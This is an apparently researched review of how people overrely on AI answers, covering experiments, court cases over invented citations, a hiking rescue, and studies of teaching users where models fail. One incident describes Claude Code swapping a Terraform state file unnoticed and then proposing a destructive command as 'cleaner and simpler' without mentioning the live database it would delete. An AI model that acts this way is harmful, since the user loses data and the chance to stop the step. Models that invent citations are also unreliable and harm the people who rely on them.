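The last column averages the results for right and wrong replies. Without an explanation or sources, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

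Explanations increased agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by almost five. Theta was right half the time, so participants' overall accuracy rose slightly even though they accepted more wrong answers. How much an explanation helps or harms therefore depends partly on how often the model is right.

Participants could barely tell good explanations from bad ones. When Theta gave an explanation but no sources, they rated how well it justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations can make errors more convincing, and they also discouraged questions that might have exposed those errors. For wrong answers without sources, adding an explanation cut the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%.

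Sources were more useful than explanations. When an answer had no explanation, sources raised agreement with right answers by about six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. The researchers assigned both sources and explanations at random, so the effects of each are causal.

It is less clear how much opening the links helped. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Opening the links probably helped, but the people who did so may also have been more careful or already suspicious.

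These sources were real, relevant and generally accurate. Citations that only appear to support a model can do harm, as in Chanda and colleagues' experiment with physicians.

Contradictions in the explanations helped some participants notice wrong answers. One of Theta's explanations stated that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction of this kind. Participants agreed with those wrong answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation for a wrong answer was consistent.

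This comparison is weaker evidence of causation, because the contradictions occurred naturally in three questions. People may have found the wrong answers to those questions less plausible anyway. Even if the contradictions caused the whole difference, about seven in ten participants still gave the wrong answer. Looking for contradictions is worthwhile, but a consistent explanation is no evidence that the answer is right.

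### Conversational tone

A friendly or personal tone can make false information more credible. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested this with 477 people who believed they were trying out an AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list and received incorrect information in a reply that varied in how conversational it was. Participants found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State news release (McVerry, 2026).

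One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Liao and Sundar think a conversational style weakens people's usual belief that machines lack human intuition and judgment. The replies also seem tailored to the user, Sundar adds, because they address a specific question, but a model can tailor a false reply just as easily as a true one.

The researchers also varied how participants could check the information. One group saw only a small icon warning that it might be incorrect. Two groups had a button for checking whether evidence supported it, which was optional for one group and compulsory for the other. A fourth group had no way to verify the information.

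Trust fell only among participants who clicked a verification button. Seeing the icon alone didn't lower it. When verification was optional, nearly half of the participants used it. Because they chose to check, some of their lower trust may reflect scepticism they already had. The compulsory button avoids that problem, but McVerry doesn't report its effect separately.

The experiment supports a causal effect of tone, although the news release doesn't give the size of the effect. Because the assistant always gave incorrect information, the experiment couldn't test whether a friendly tone increases trust in correct answers or whether verification makes people reject too many of them.

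### Giving up "I don't know"

In many of these experiments, participants had to choose or rate an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, examined whether access to AI changes people's decision to answer at all. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer.

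Some participants also had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got these questions wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, the model answered live. After about 10% of requests to it failed, the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. In the repeat, participants without AI access declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those with access declined only 3%.

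The next three experiments also measured how many answers were right. The figures below are per 100 questions, for participants who were not paid for accuracy. Wrong answers are the remainder.

| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI → with AI | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, with confidence ratings | 17 → 1 | 28 → 10 | 55 → 89 |
| Advice on request, no confidence ratings | 32 → 2 | 28 → 11 | 40 → 87 |
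| Advice shown automatically | 35 → 1 | 27 → 7 | 38 → 92 |

Across the three experiments, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Some participants must have followed the advice on questions they would otherwise have got right, because accuracy wouldn't have fallen if they had used it only when they had no idea of the answer. The last row also shows that the effect doesn't depend on people asking for help, which matters because search engines and writing programs now often display AI answers unprompted.

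Only one experiment measured confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence averaged 29.6 without AI, close to the 28% of answers that were right, and 75.9 with AI, when only 10% were right. The averages include people who declined to answer, so confidence could have risen partly because people with AI stopped saying "I don't know". But even if everyone who declined had reported zero confidence, the remaining answers in the group without AI would have averaged only about 36.

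Paying participants for accuracy helped only slightly. In some groups, they gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer. In the experiment where every question came with a reminder of these terms, payment reduced requests for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six. It raised the share of "I don't know" responses from 2% to 8% and the share of right answers from 11% to 16%. Without AI, paid participants declined to answer 41% of the questions.

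At those rates, a participant would lose about 3 cents on average over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but none of the three experiments supported this. Payment and AI access affected that willingness largely independently.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, following it can't count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants didn't know the researchers had chosen questions the model would fail. Film trivia looks like something a chatbot would know, and in the researchers' tests, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the questions correctly, although all three failed the hardest one. Someone who expected similar accuracy from the assistant could reasonably have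 followed its advice. The lost right answers are better evidence of overreliance, since people who could have answered correctly had some reason to doubt the advice.

The experiments randomly assigned AI access, so they show what access caused, but they don't isolate the effect of fluency. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond, but participants may instead have felt that any answer was better than none. Testing the fluency explanation would require comparing fluent advice with awkward or hesitant advice, or with the same advice from a person.

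### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from delegating a task while still thinking about the result, as someone might with a calculator. Unlike Marcoccia and colleagues, they gave participants both right and wrong advice, but they didn't measure whether people would decline to answer.

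The study used seven reasoning puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. In the first of three experiments, 121 participants worked alone and 238 could consult a version of ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

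| | Worked alone | AI gave right answers | AI gave wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of puzzles on which participants consulted the AI | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Advice followed when consulted | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Participants' accuracy on all puzzles | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

Participants followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice. But the 79.8% figure overstates how often the AI changed their minds, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of on their own, and some participants would have made the same mistake without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, since it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups.

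Access to the AI also raised participants' average reported confidence by almost 12 points, to 77.0% compared with 65.3% without it. About half of the AI's answers were wrong, so participants' overall accuracy with it was about 51%, an increase of around five points.

Across the three experiments, which had 1,372 participants, neither time pressure nor payment with feedback after each puzzle eliminated the pattern. Participants were more likely to follow the AI's wrong answers if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they did better on a reasoning test. These are correlations, so they don't show that lowering someone's trust would make them better at spotting errors.

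The experiments provide strong evidence that people accept plausible wrong advice, but weaker evidence that they stop thinking. Shaw and Nave infer surrender mainly from participants' answers, but a person could read an explanation carefully and still find it convincing. A summary of the research by Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports their view that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but experiments with seven puzzles can't support such a broad claim.

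### From susceptibility to everyday errors

Experiments that use deliberately wrong advice can show how people respond to errors, but not how often they would meet them in ordinary use. People are misled at a rate equal to the model's error rate multiplied by the share of wrong answers they accept. If they accept 80% of wrong answers, a model that errs half the time will mislead them on 40 of every 100 questions, and one that errs 5% of the time will mislead them on four.

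The acceptance rate may change, however, because people may check less when they rarely see errors and become more careful after catching one. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" becomes as rare when AI advice is usually right. Kim and colleagues told participants not to search the web, which removed a check that people have at home or at work.

People could be more careful in everyday use than in experiments, since a wrong answer about their own health or money matters more to them than one about a film. But they are also often in a hurry, and polished output may look ready to use, which could make them less careful. Records of real use are a better guide to which effect is stronger.

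## Incidents and usage records: real failures sorted

Court orders, rescue reports and engineers' post-mortems show what happens when people act on wrong AI answers outside the laboratory. They mostly cover failures that caused visible trouble. When a user heeds an AI's stated uncertainty or catches an error in time, there is nothing to report, so these records overrepresent confident errors and can't be used to calculate an error rate. But they often include enough detail to work out what could have warned the user and which check would have caught the error.

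### Invented citations in court

In May 2026, Jerry Edwards Jr, a US district judge in Louisiana, fined a lawyer $1,000 for a motion written with Claude. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk had found invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reviewing it. Edwards found seven quotations that either didn't appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them.

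The task alone gave the lawyer reason to doubt the draft. A July 2025 ruling quoted by Reason (2025), a US magazine, had already told lawyers not to use generative AI for research without verifying the results, and Edwards wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse". The first draft also contained the same kind of error, which was a more specific warning. Asking Claude to fix it wasn't an independent check, because the model that had invented the quotations also wrote the corrections.

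The text of the motion contained no such warning. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who maintains a database of these cases, told the news agency AFP that legal citations always have the same format, so a model can easily produce fake ones. Before chatbots, that format was good evidence that a case existed. Eugene Volokh of UCLA's law school says in the Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026) that lawyers expected opponents to spin the record, but citing a nonexistent case was "basically unheard of" until a few years ago.

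Opening each ruling and searching for the quoted words would have caught the errors. Confirming that the cases existed wouldn't have been enough. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes the legal website LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors. Invented cases made up 53% of them, but another 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% attributed false quotations to judges. Someone who only looked up the case names could miss almost half of the errors.

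Invented citations can also mislead people who never used a chatbot. The Los Angeles Times article describes a custody fight over a Labrador named Kyra in which one lawyer filed two invented citations. The opposing firm repeated them in its own filings, including a draft order that the judge signed. The lawyer who first used the citations could have foreseen the error, but the firm and the judge received them from a lawyer, so they had less reason to expect a chatbot's typical errors.

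Review by a colleague doesn't necessarily help either. The Daily Journal reports that in the Alabama case *Johnson v. Dunn*, a lawyer sent draft motions to a partner for review, and the partner added citations from ChatGPT without verifying them. Judges' staff have made similar mistakes. In October 2026, a US appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge after a law clerk used AI to draft an order. According to the law firm Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), the order cited a nonexistent ruling, misidentified the parties and referred to declarations by fictitious people. Anyone who compared the order with the case file could have seen some of these errors.

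### A request to improve the writing

Another lawyer said he had drafted an appeal himself and asked ChatGPT only to improve the writing, according to Datamation's *California Judge Slaps Lawyer with $10,000 Fine for ChatGPT-Generated Brief*. He filed the result without reading it and told the court he hadn't known the tool might insert citations or invent material.

Many users would see this as ordinary editing. Even someone who knows that chatbots invent cases when asked for precedents might not expect it when asking for better prose. If the lawyer's account is accurate, this error belongs with those that nothing in the task or the answer made obvious to the user. Tests have since shown that models often change content when they rewrite documents, so a user who knows about those tests could now foresee such an error.

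This case calls for a different check from the one in Louisiana. The lawyer could have compared his own draft with ChatGPT's version in a file-comparison program, which would have marked every new citation. He could then have looked up only those, assuming he had verified the citations in his original.

### What the count of court cases measures

Charlotin's database listed 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the vendor Vaquill's blog (2026). In late March, the Los Angeles Times had put the total at 1,174. Legal Reader reports 574 US cases for the first half of 2026, compared with 526 for all of 2025.

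These figures count court decisions, not all the filings that contain invented material. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated content, with some exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Volokh believes thousands of others may have escaped notice. The count is therefore strong evidence that the failure keeps happening despite wide publicity, and it probably understates how many filings are affected.

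The increase in reported errors could come from wider use of AI, from judges checking more carefully, or from better reporting to a database that relies partly on the public, so it doesn't show that models have become less accurate. It also doesn't show how often AI-assisted filings contain such errors, because that would require knowing how many lawyers and litigants used AI without making them.

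LawDistrict found that 60% of the US cases involved people who represented themselves. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may not know about a limitation that judges expect every lawyer to know. Documenting a limitation makes an error foreseeable in principle, but helps only users who have heard about the limitation.

### The hikers on Mount Shasta

On 30 August 2026, three novice hikers set out for the summit of Mount Shasta in California after planning the trip largely with Google's Gemini. CBS News' *Hikers rescued from California's Mount Shasta* reports that they left their camp at about 8,400 feet at 3 a.m., expecting an eight-hour ascent. They reached the summit at 7 p.m. and went down in the dark. After calling the sheriff's office for directions, they strayed into a canyon, where one injured his knee. They spent the night there, and rangers reached them the next morning.

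The hikers told a sheriff's deputy that they had relied on Gemini for information about the route and what to pack. According to Engadget's *Don't rely on AI to plan anything*, Gemini estimated that the climb would take eight hours and recommended simple carbohydrates because fats "take too long to digest". The sheriff's office said Gemini had also recommended far too little food and water. Because these details come from the hikers' account rather than the conversation itself, it is unclear whether they told Gemini they were novices or whether its answers included a time to turn back.

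Based on the hikers' account, the planning error was foreseeable from the task but not from Gemini's answer. How long a climb takes depends on the group's fitness and experience and on the conditions that day, and the hikers may not have given Gemini these details. They said the answer gave a definite number of hours and a reason for the choice of food, both of which can look like expertise.

A call to the local ranger station, which the sheriff's office recommends, could have caught the error. The Mount Shasta Avalanche Center advises climbers to start between 2 and 5 a.m. and to turn around by noon or 1 p.m. Its route notes can also help with packing. In *Clear Creek* (2022), the center's report on one popular route, a ranger warns that the only water comes from springs at about 8,300 feet, so climbers have to carry enough for the whole climb above them.

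It is much harder to say whether Gemini's advice caused the rescue. The sheriff's office called relying on it "a critical misstep". Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, partly disagreed, saying in Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026) that the information "wasn't terrible" and that the hikers had "poor mountain sense" and made bad decisions.

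The timeline partly supports Meyers. An eight-hour climb that began at 3 a.m. would have ended at 11 a.m. By noon, the hikers were still seven hours from the summit, so they could see that the estimate was wrong while they had daylight to turn back. But a more realistic estimate might have persuaded them not to try the climb in one day, and more food and water would have made the night less dangerous. Both the advice and the decision to continue may have contributed.

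People also get lost on Mount Shasta without using a chatbot. MyRCNS's *Three hikers rescued after cold night lost on Mount Shasta* (2020) describes a similar incident two years before ChatGPT came out. In August 2025, two climbers became disoriented while descending the Clear Creek route, and one later died. The rangers' account in the Mount Shasta Avalanche Center's *Mount Shasta Wilderness 2025 Search & Rescue Incident Narratives* lists a storm, poor equipment, ignored symptoms of altitude illness and unfamiliar terrain among the causes, and doesn't mention AI. To find out whether chatbots make such accidents more likely, researchers would have to compare climbers who planned their trips with a chatbot and similar climbers who didn't.

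Incident databases can hide this uncertainty. In the OECD's incident monitor, the AI-generated summary for *AI-Guided Hike Leads to Rescue on Mount Shasta* (2026) describes the event as harm caused by overreliance on AI guidance. Anyone who counted such entries by cause would treat the cause as settled, even though the sheriff's office and the lead ranger differ on it.

Meyers also described a simpler case from the same year, in which a woman camping in a prohibited area told him that ChatGPT had said she could camp there. If she reported the answer correctly, it was wrong and led directly to her mistake. Local rules are facts that users should check with the authority that sets them, and a ranger station could have given her the right answer.

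### A warning that a user overrode

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses. In February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running code, to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service. He planned to add it to the setup that already ran the course platform. He writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on his blog alexeyondata, that Claude tried to talk him out of combining the two. He went ahead anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

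Both sites now depended on Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a written description. Terraform records what already exists in a state file, which Grigorev had left on his old computer. Without that file, Terraform started to build everything again. He noticed the unexpectedly long list of new resources, stopped the process and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates.

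While Claude was doing this, Grigorev gave it an archive from his old computer that included the missing state file. He didn't notice that Claude had unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform. Claude then proposed deleting the resources with a single Terraform command because this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it go ahead. The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of student submissions, and its automatic backups. Amazon's support team found a copy he couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours later.

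Claude's first recommendation was a useful warning that Grigorev ignored. It counts as a hedge only in a broad sense, because it expressed concern about a plan rather than doubt about a fact. Ignoring it exposed the course platform to a mistake made while working on another site. If Grigorev had followed the advice, that mistake would probably have done much less damage.

The later message proposed a destructive command with a sensible-sounding reason and didn't mention the live database. The model had given a warning earlier in the conversation, which the user overrode, but at the most dangerous step its confident proposal gave him no reason to stop. A user who has seen a model raise concerns can't assume that it will do so again when the risk is greater.

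Terraform can list everything it is about to delete, and reading that list would have shown that the database was on it. Grigorev now reviews every plan himself and runs the commands by hand. He also keeps backups outside Terraform's control, which would limit the damage if he missed something.

Grigorev says the incident was his fault because he relied too much on the agent. Fortune (2026) attributes it to a setup mistake on the new laptop. Both explanations can be true, since the missing file, the shared setup and the unreviewed command all contributed. His post gives a clear sequence of events, but one incident can't show how often Claude's warnings are justified. Users would need to know that to decide how much weight to give a warning.

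### Checking finished-looking work

Incidents show what happened when a check was missing, while usage records can show how often people check in ordinary conversations, including those where nothing went wrong. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude, each with several exchanges, from one week in January 2026. Another version of Claude recorded whether each conversation showed any of 11 behaviours that Anthropic considers signs of skilled use, such as asking the model to explain its reasoning.

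Claude produced a document, code, an interactive tool or similar output in 1,209 of the conversations. The table compares these with the other 8,621.

| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced such output |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |
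| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Questioned the reasoning | −3.1 |

Users gave more instructions for this kind of work but were less likely to question the result, possibly because polished output looks finished. That would fit the experiments in which people put more trust in longer, more detailed answers that were no more accurate.

Anthropic also suggests that users may check the output outside the chat, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague, and that factual accuracy may matter less for some of these tasks, such as designing a web page. It can't tell from the conversations alone which explanation applies. Grigorev, for example, discovered his loss by opening the course platform and then Amazon's control panel, and neither step would have appeared in a chat transcript unless he had mentioned it.

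The index also doesn't record whether Claude's answers were right, so fewer checks don't necessarily mean more accepted errors. The differences would be more worrying if they were larger for documents with mistakes, but the study didn't measure this.

Anthropic also reports that users who refined their work over several exchanges were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning. It recommends continuing the conversation and asking follow-up questions. This may be good advice, but the comparison doesn't establish that it works. People who are already careful may have longer conversations, and longer conversations offer more chances to ask critical questions.

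All these data and the analysis come from Anthropic, which sells Claude and used its own models to classify the behaviour. The company acknowledges that its users probably include many early adopters and that these results are correlations. Outside researchers would need access to similar conversations to test the findings.

### Behaviour that accompanies overreliance

To study how users behave when they accept errors, researchers have to know which answers are wrong. So Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors in a chatbot based on GPT-4. Their 77 participants ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking, changed 11 facts from the article and included 20 false travel details,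 such as wrong admission prices.

For the summary and the trip, overreliance was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final work. For the ranking, it was based on how much worse participants did with the chatbot than without it. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers cut these records into segments of 10 to 60 seconds, used a program to group similar segments, and compared the overreliance scores of the people in each group.

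| Task | With higher overreliance | With lower overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Summary | Scrolled quickly and pasted long blocks | Made small edits at specific points |
| Summary and trip | – | Read the task page carefully at the start |
| Ranking | Returned to the chatbot's answer for each item | Read the answer, then ranked the items independently |
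| Ranking | Hesitated and questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | – |

One participant with low overreliance asked the chatbot about conditions on the moon and how each item could be used there, then ranked the items. Others wrote most of the summary themselves and took only a few sentences from the chatbot. These participants used the chatbot as a source for their own answers, so they had something to compare its claims with.

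These patterns are plausible warning signs, but they are weaker evidence about what causes overreliance. Someone who pastes a whole paragraph with a planted error will usually have that error in the final text, so the behaviour and the score partly measure the same thing. Participants also had only 15 minutes per task and were told to use the chatbot, so copying may have been a reasonable way to finish on time. Of the 54 groups of segments that passed the researchers' reliability checks, 36 had no clear link to high or low overreliance. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance.

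The study also didn't measure underreliance, so its results can't be used to separate careful users from users who distrust everything. A participant who rejected all the chatbot's suggestions would have scored low on overreliance for the summary and the trip.

The hesitation pattern is based on only nine participants, but it shows how doubt can fail to protect a user. One participant with high overreliance got the chatbot's ranking, discussed the points of disagreement with it and reported that "it convinced me". A follow-up message from this group asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Like the Louisiana lawyer, these participants raised their doubts with the system that had made the error.

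That strategy may work better in practice than it did in the experiment, where the researchers had told the chatbot to defend its false rankings. An ordinary chatbot might have corrected itself, as Claude usually did when asked how the car would get washed. But users can't know in advance whether a model will correct an error or justify it, so they have reason to consult a separate source when they doubt a fact.

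## Teaching experiments: whether people can learn where a model fails

Users can't check every answer, so it helps to know which questions a particular model tends to get wrong. Most people work this out for themselves by seeing how the model does on a few questions and guessing how it will do on others. Researchers have studied how people make these guesses and whether lessons about a model's weak points improve the guesses.

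### What people infer from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 guesses about how a language model would perform on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and reasoning puzzles. Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate.

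For most randomly paired questions, participants didn't change their estimate. A program trained on their responses predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would probably change people's expectations about a question on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom probably wouldn't change their expectations about arithmetic. The average predicted probability of a revision was 46% after wrong answers and 32% after right ones.

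Such inferences usually work for people. Someone who can calculate how much of a pay rise a household will spend can also do basic arithmetic. But Llama-2 70B answered a question of that kind correctly and then got a sum wrong. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a similar mismatch, in which a model does well on one test of a concept, such as defining it, but badly on another that anyone who understood the concept would find easy.

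This mismatch can make a more capable model less reliable in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The first model's user sees that it can only do arithmetic and asks it nothing else. The second model's user sees it solve advanced problems and trusts it with all mathematics. If each user asks 100 questions of each kind they trust their model to answer, the weaker model gets all 100 right and the stronger one gets 200 of 300 right. The stronger model still gives 100 more right answers, so whether its user is worse off depends on how much harm the 100 wrong ones do.

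Vafa and colleagues scored eight real models in a way that takes this harm into account:

$$\ell_\alpha = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

y is 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's estimate of the chance of a correct answer, and α is the weight on the model's errors. A person should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The table lists average scores for three of the models, rescaled so that the maximum is 1.

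| Confidence required before using the model | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B, a small model | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at 50% and worst at 99%. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. A model that is right more often raises people's expectations more often, including for questions it will get wrong.

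But the reversal is small. At 99%, the scores imply that people would give both Alpaca and GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of being right on questions the models got wrong, with GPT-4 only one or two points higher. At 90%, GPT-4 was still ahead. The estimates of b came from the trained program, and no participant chose which questions to give GPT-4. The study is therefore good evidence about how people generalise, but weaker evidence that stronger models do worse in practice.

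### Whether experience corrects these expectations

Later experiments have tested related ideas but have not repeated that survey. For one set of experiments in *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) used 414 school maths problems on which ChatGPT's accuracy was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard, although this expectation was about half as strong as for a human.

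They then tested whether feedback would correct such expectations. In each of 60 rounds, 117 participants gave a problem to either a person or an AI and learned whether the answer was right. People got 78% of blue problems and 23% of green problems right, while the AI got 66% of each. The best policy was to give blue problems to people and green ones to the AI, which gives an average accuracy of 72%, compared with 66% from using the AI for everything.

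When the AI had a name and seemed to type its answers, 55% of participants found the best policy and 34% chose the AI for both colours. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% found the best policy and 15% chose the AI for both. Most people can therefore learn a simple pattern from experience, and a less human presentation helps. But chatbot users' questions aren't visibly sorted into groups, so users have to work out which kinds of question differ in reliability as well as how often the AI gets each kind right.

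People can also infer too much from a strange mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real errors by a parenting chatbot. The errors were equally useless as answers, but only some misunderstood the question in a way a person might. For example, a person asked which car seat to buy might explain where to install it, but would be less likely to give advice on baby food. Of the participants who saw the less humanlike errors, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more humanlike ones. Most of the chatbot's answers overall were useful, so a few odd errors may have discouraged people from using a good tool.

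A later experiment didn't find the same effect. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, and its failures were on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a difference that was not significant.

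Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept failures on easy tasks if the pattern is clear. In their experiment, the errors were all at one end of the difficulty scale and participants saw the diagrams roughly in order, so the pattern was easy to notice. The experiment didn't vary how clear the pattern was, so this explanation still needs testing. If it is right, teaching could help by making a less obvious pattern clear.

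Some evidence suggests that people don't find such patterns on their own. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. Human judgments of difficulty are a useful guide in some fields. In *SciPredict* (2026), which asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments, models did better on the questions that human experts rated as easier. But tasks that are easy for people can be hard for models. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which used visual tasks such as counting tangled loops, three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, got 10.6%. Users therefore need to be told in which fields they can rely on their own sense of difficulty.

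### Finding patterns and turning them into lessons

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) divides the teaching method into four stages. Researchers first give a model questions with known answers and separate its right answers from its wrong ones. An automatic method then looks for groups of questions on which the model often errs and describes each group in plain words. Next, the researchers turn these descriptions, called failure patterns, into advice such as "do not use the LLM for linear equations in one variable" and teach it with practice questions. Finally, they test whether the lessons helped.

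A pattern is worth teaching only if it accounts for a fair share of the errors and the model errs often enough when the pattern applies. Stringham and colleagues measure these two properties as

$$\mathrm{coverage}(G) = \frac{|G \cap W|}{|W|} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{error\ ratio}(G) = \frac{|G \cap W|}{|G \cap C|}$$

where G is the group of questions that fit the pattern, W is the set of questions the model got wrong and C is the set it got right. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group for each right one, so a ratio of 0.5 means that one answer in three is wrong.

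Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. The table shows three invented groups.

| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that contain a number | 150 | 450 | 75% | 0.33 |
| Unit conversions | 60 | 60 | 30% | 1.0 |
| Roman numerals | 8 | 2 | 4% | 4.0 |

A user who didn't use the model for any question with a number would avoid 150 errors but lose 450 right answers. Advice about Roman numerals would almost always be right but would rarely matter. Unit conversions make the best lesson because they are a common source of errors and the model gets half of them wrong.

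The right cut-off depends on the use. Stringham and colleagues mostly use an error ratio of 0.5, but they note that a ratio of 0.33 might justify a warning in medical diagnosis.

### Traffic lights and exam questions

The first full test of this method with a language model had mixed results. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) taught people to work with an image classifier and with GPT-3.5. The classifier detected traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads, and GPT-3.5 answered multiple-choice exam questions with a one-sentence explanation.

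The researchers looked for groups of photographs or questions where people's usual habits of relying on the AI led to mistakes, so their lessons covered the AI's strengths as well as its weaknesses. Their program represented each photograph or question as a point in a mathematical space, with similar items close together, and searched the space for these groups. A language model then described each group based on examples from inside and outside it.

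The first descriptions could be too broad. In one example, the language model described a group of photographs as highways at night but missed that the roads were nearly empty. The program found a photograph of a busy street at night that fitted the description but wasn't in the group, and the language model used it to write a more precise description. In an earlier study by members of the same team, participants had to describe the patterns themselves, and only half described them accurately.

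Each lesson began with one example from a group. Participants answered it with the AI's help and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then saw the description of the group, advice on whether to rely on the AI there, accuracy figures and more examples. At the end, participants repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

| Average accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
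| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| After lessons, with advice also on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Advice on screen, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, but the result was only just significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). When the screen also showed advice for each photograph, the same participants did less well, and their advantage over people without lessons was no longer significant. The benefit of lessons is therefore plausible but uncertain.

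On exam questions, lessons made no measurable difference, though the margin of error allows for a benefit of up to about four points.

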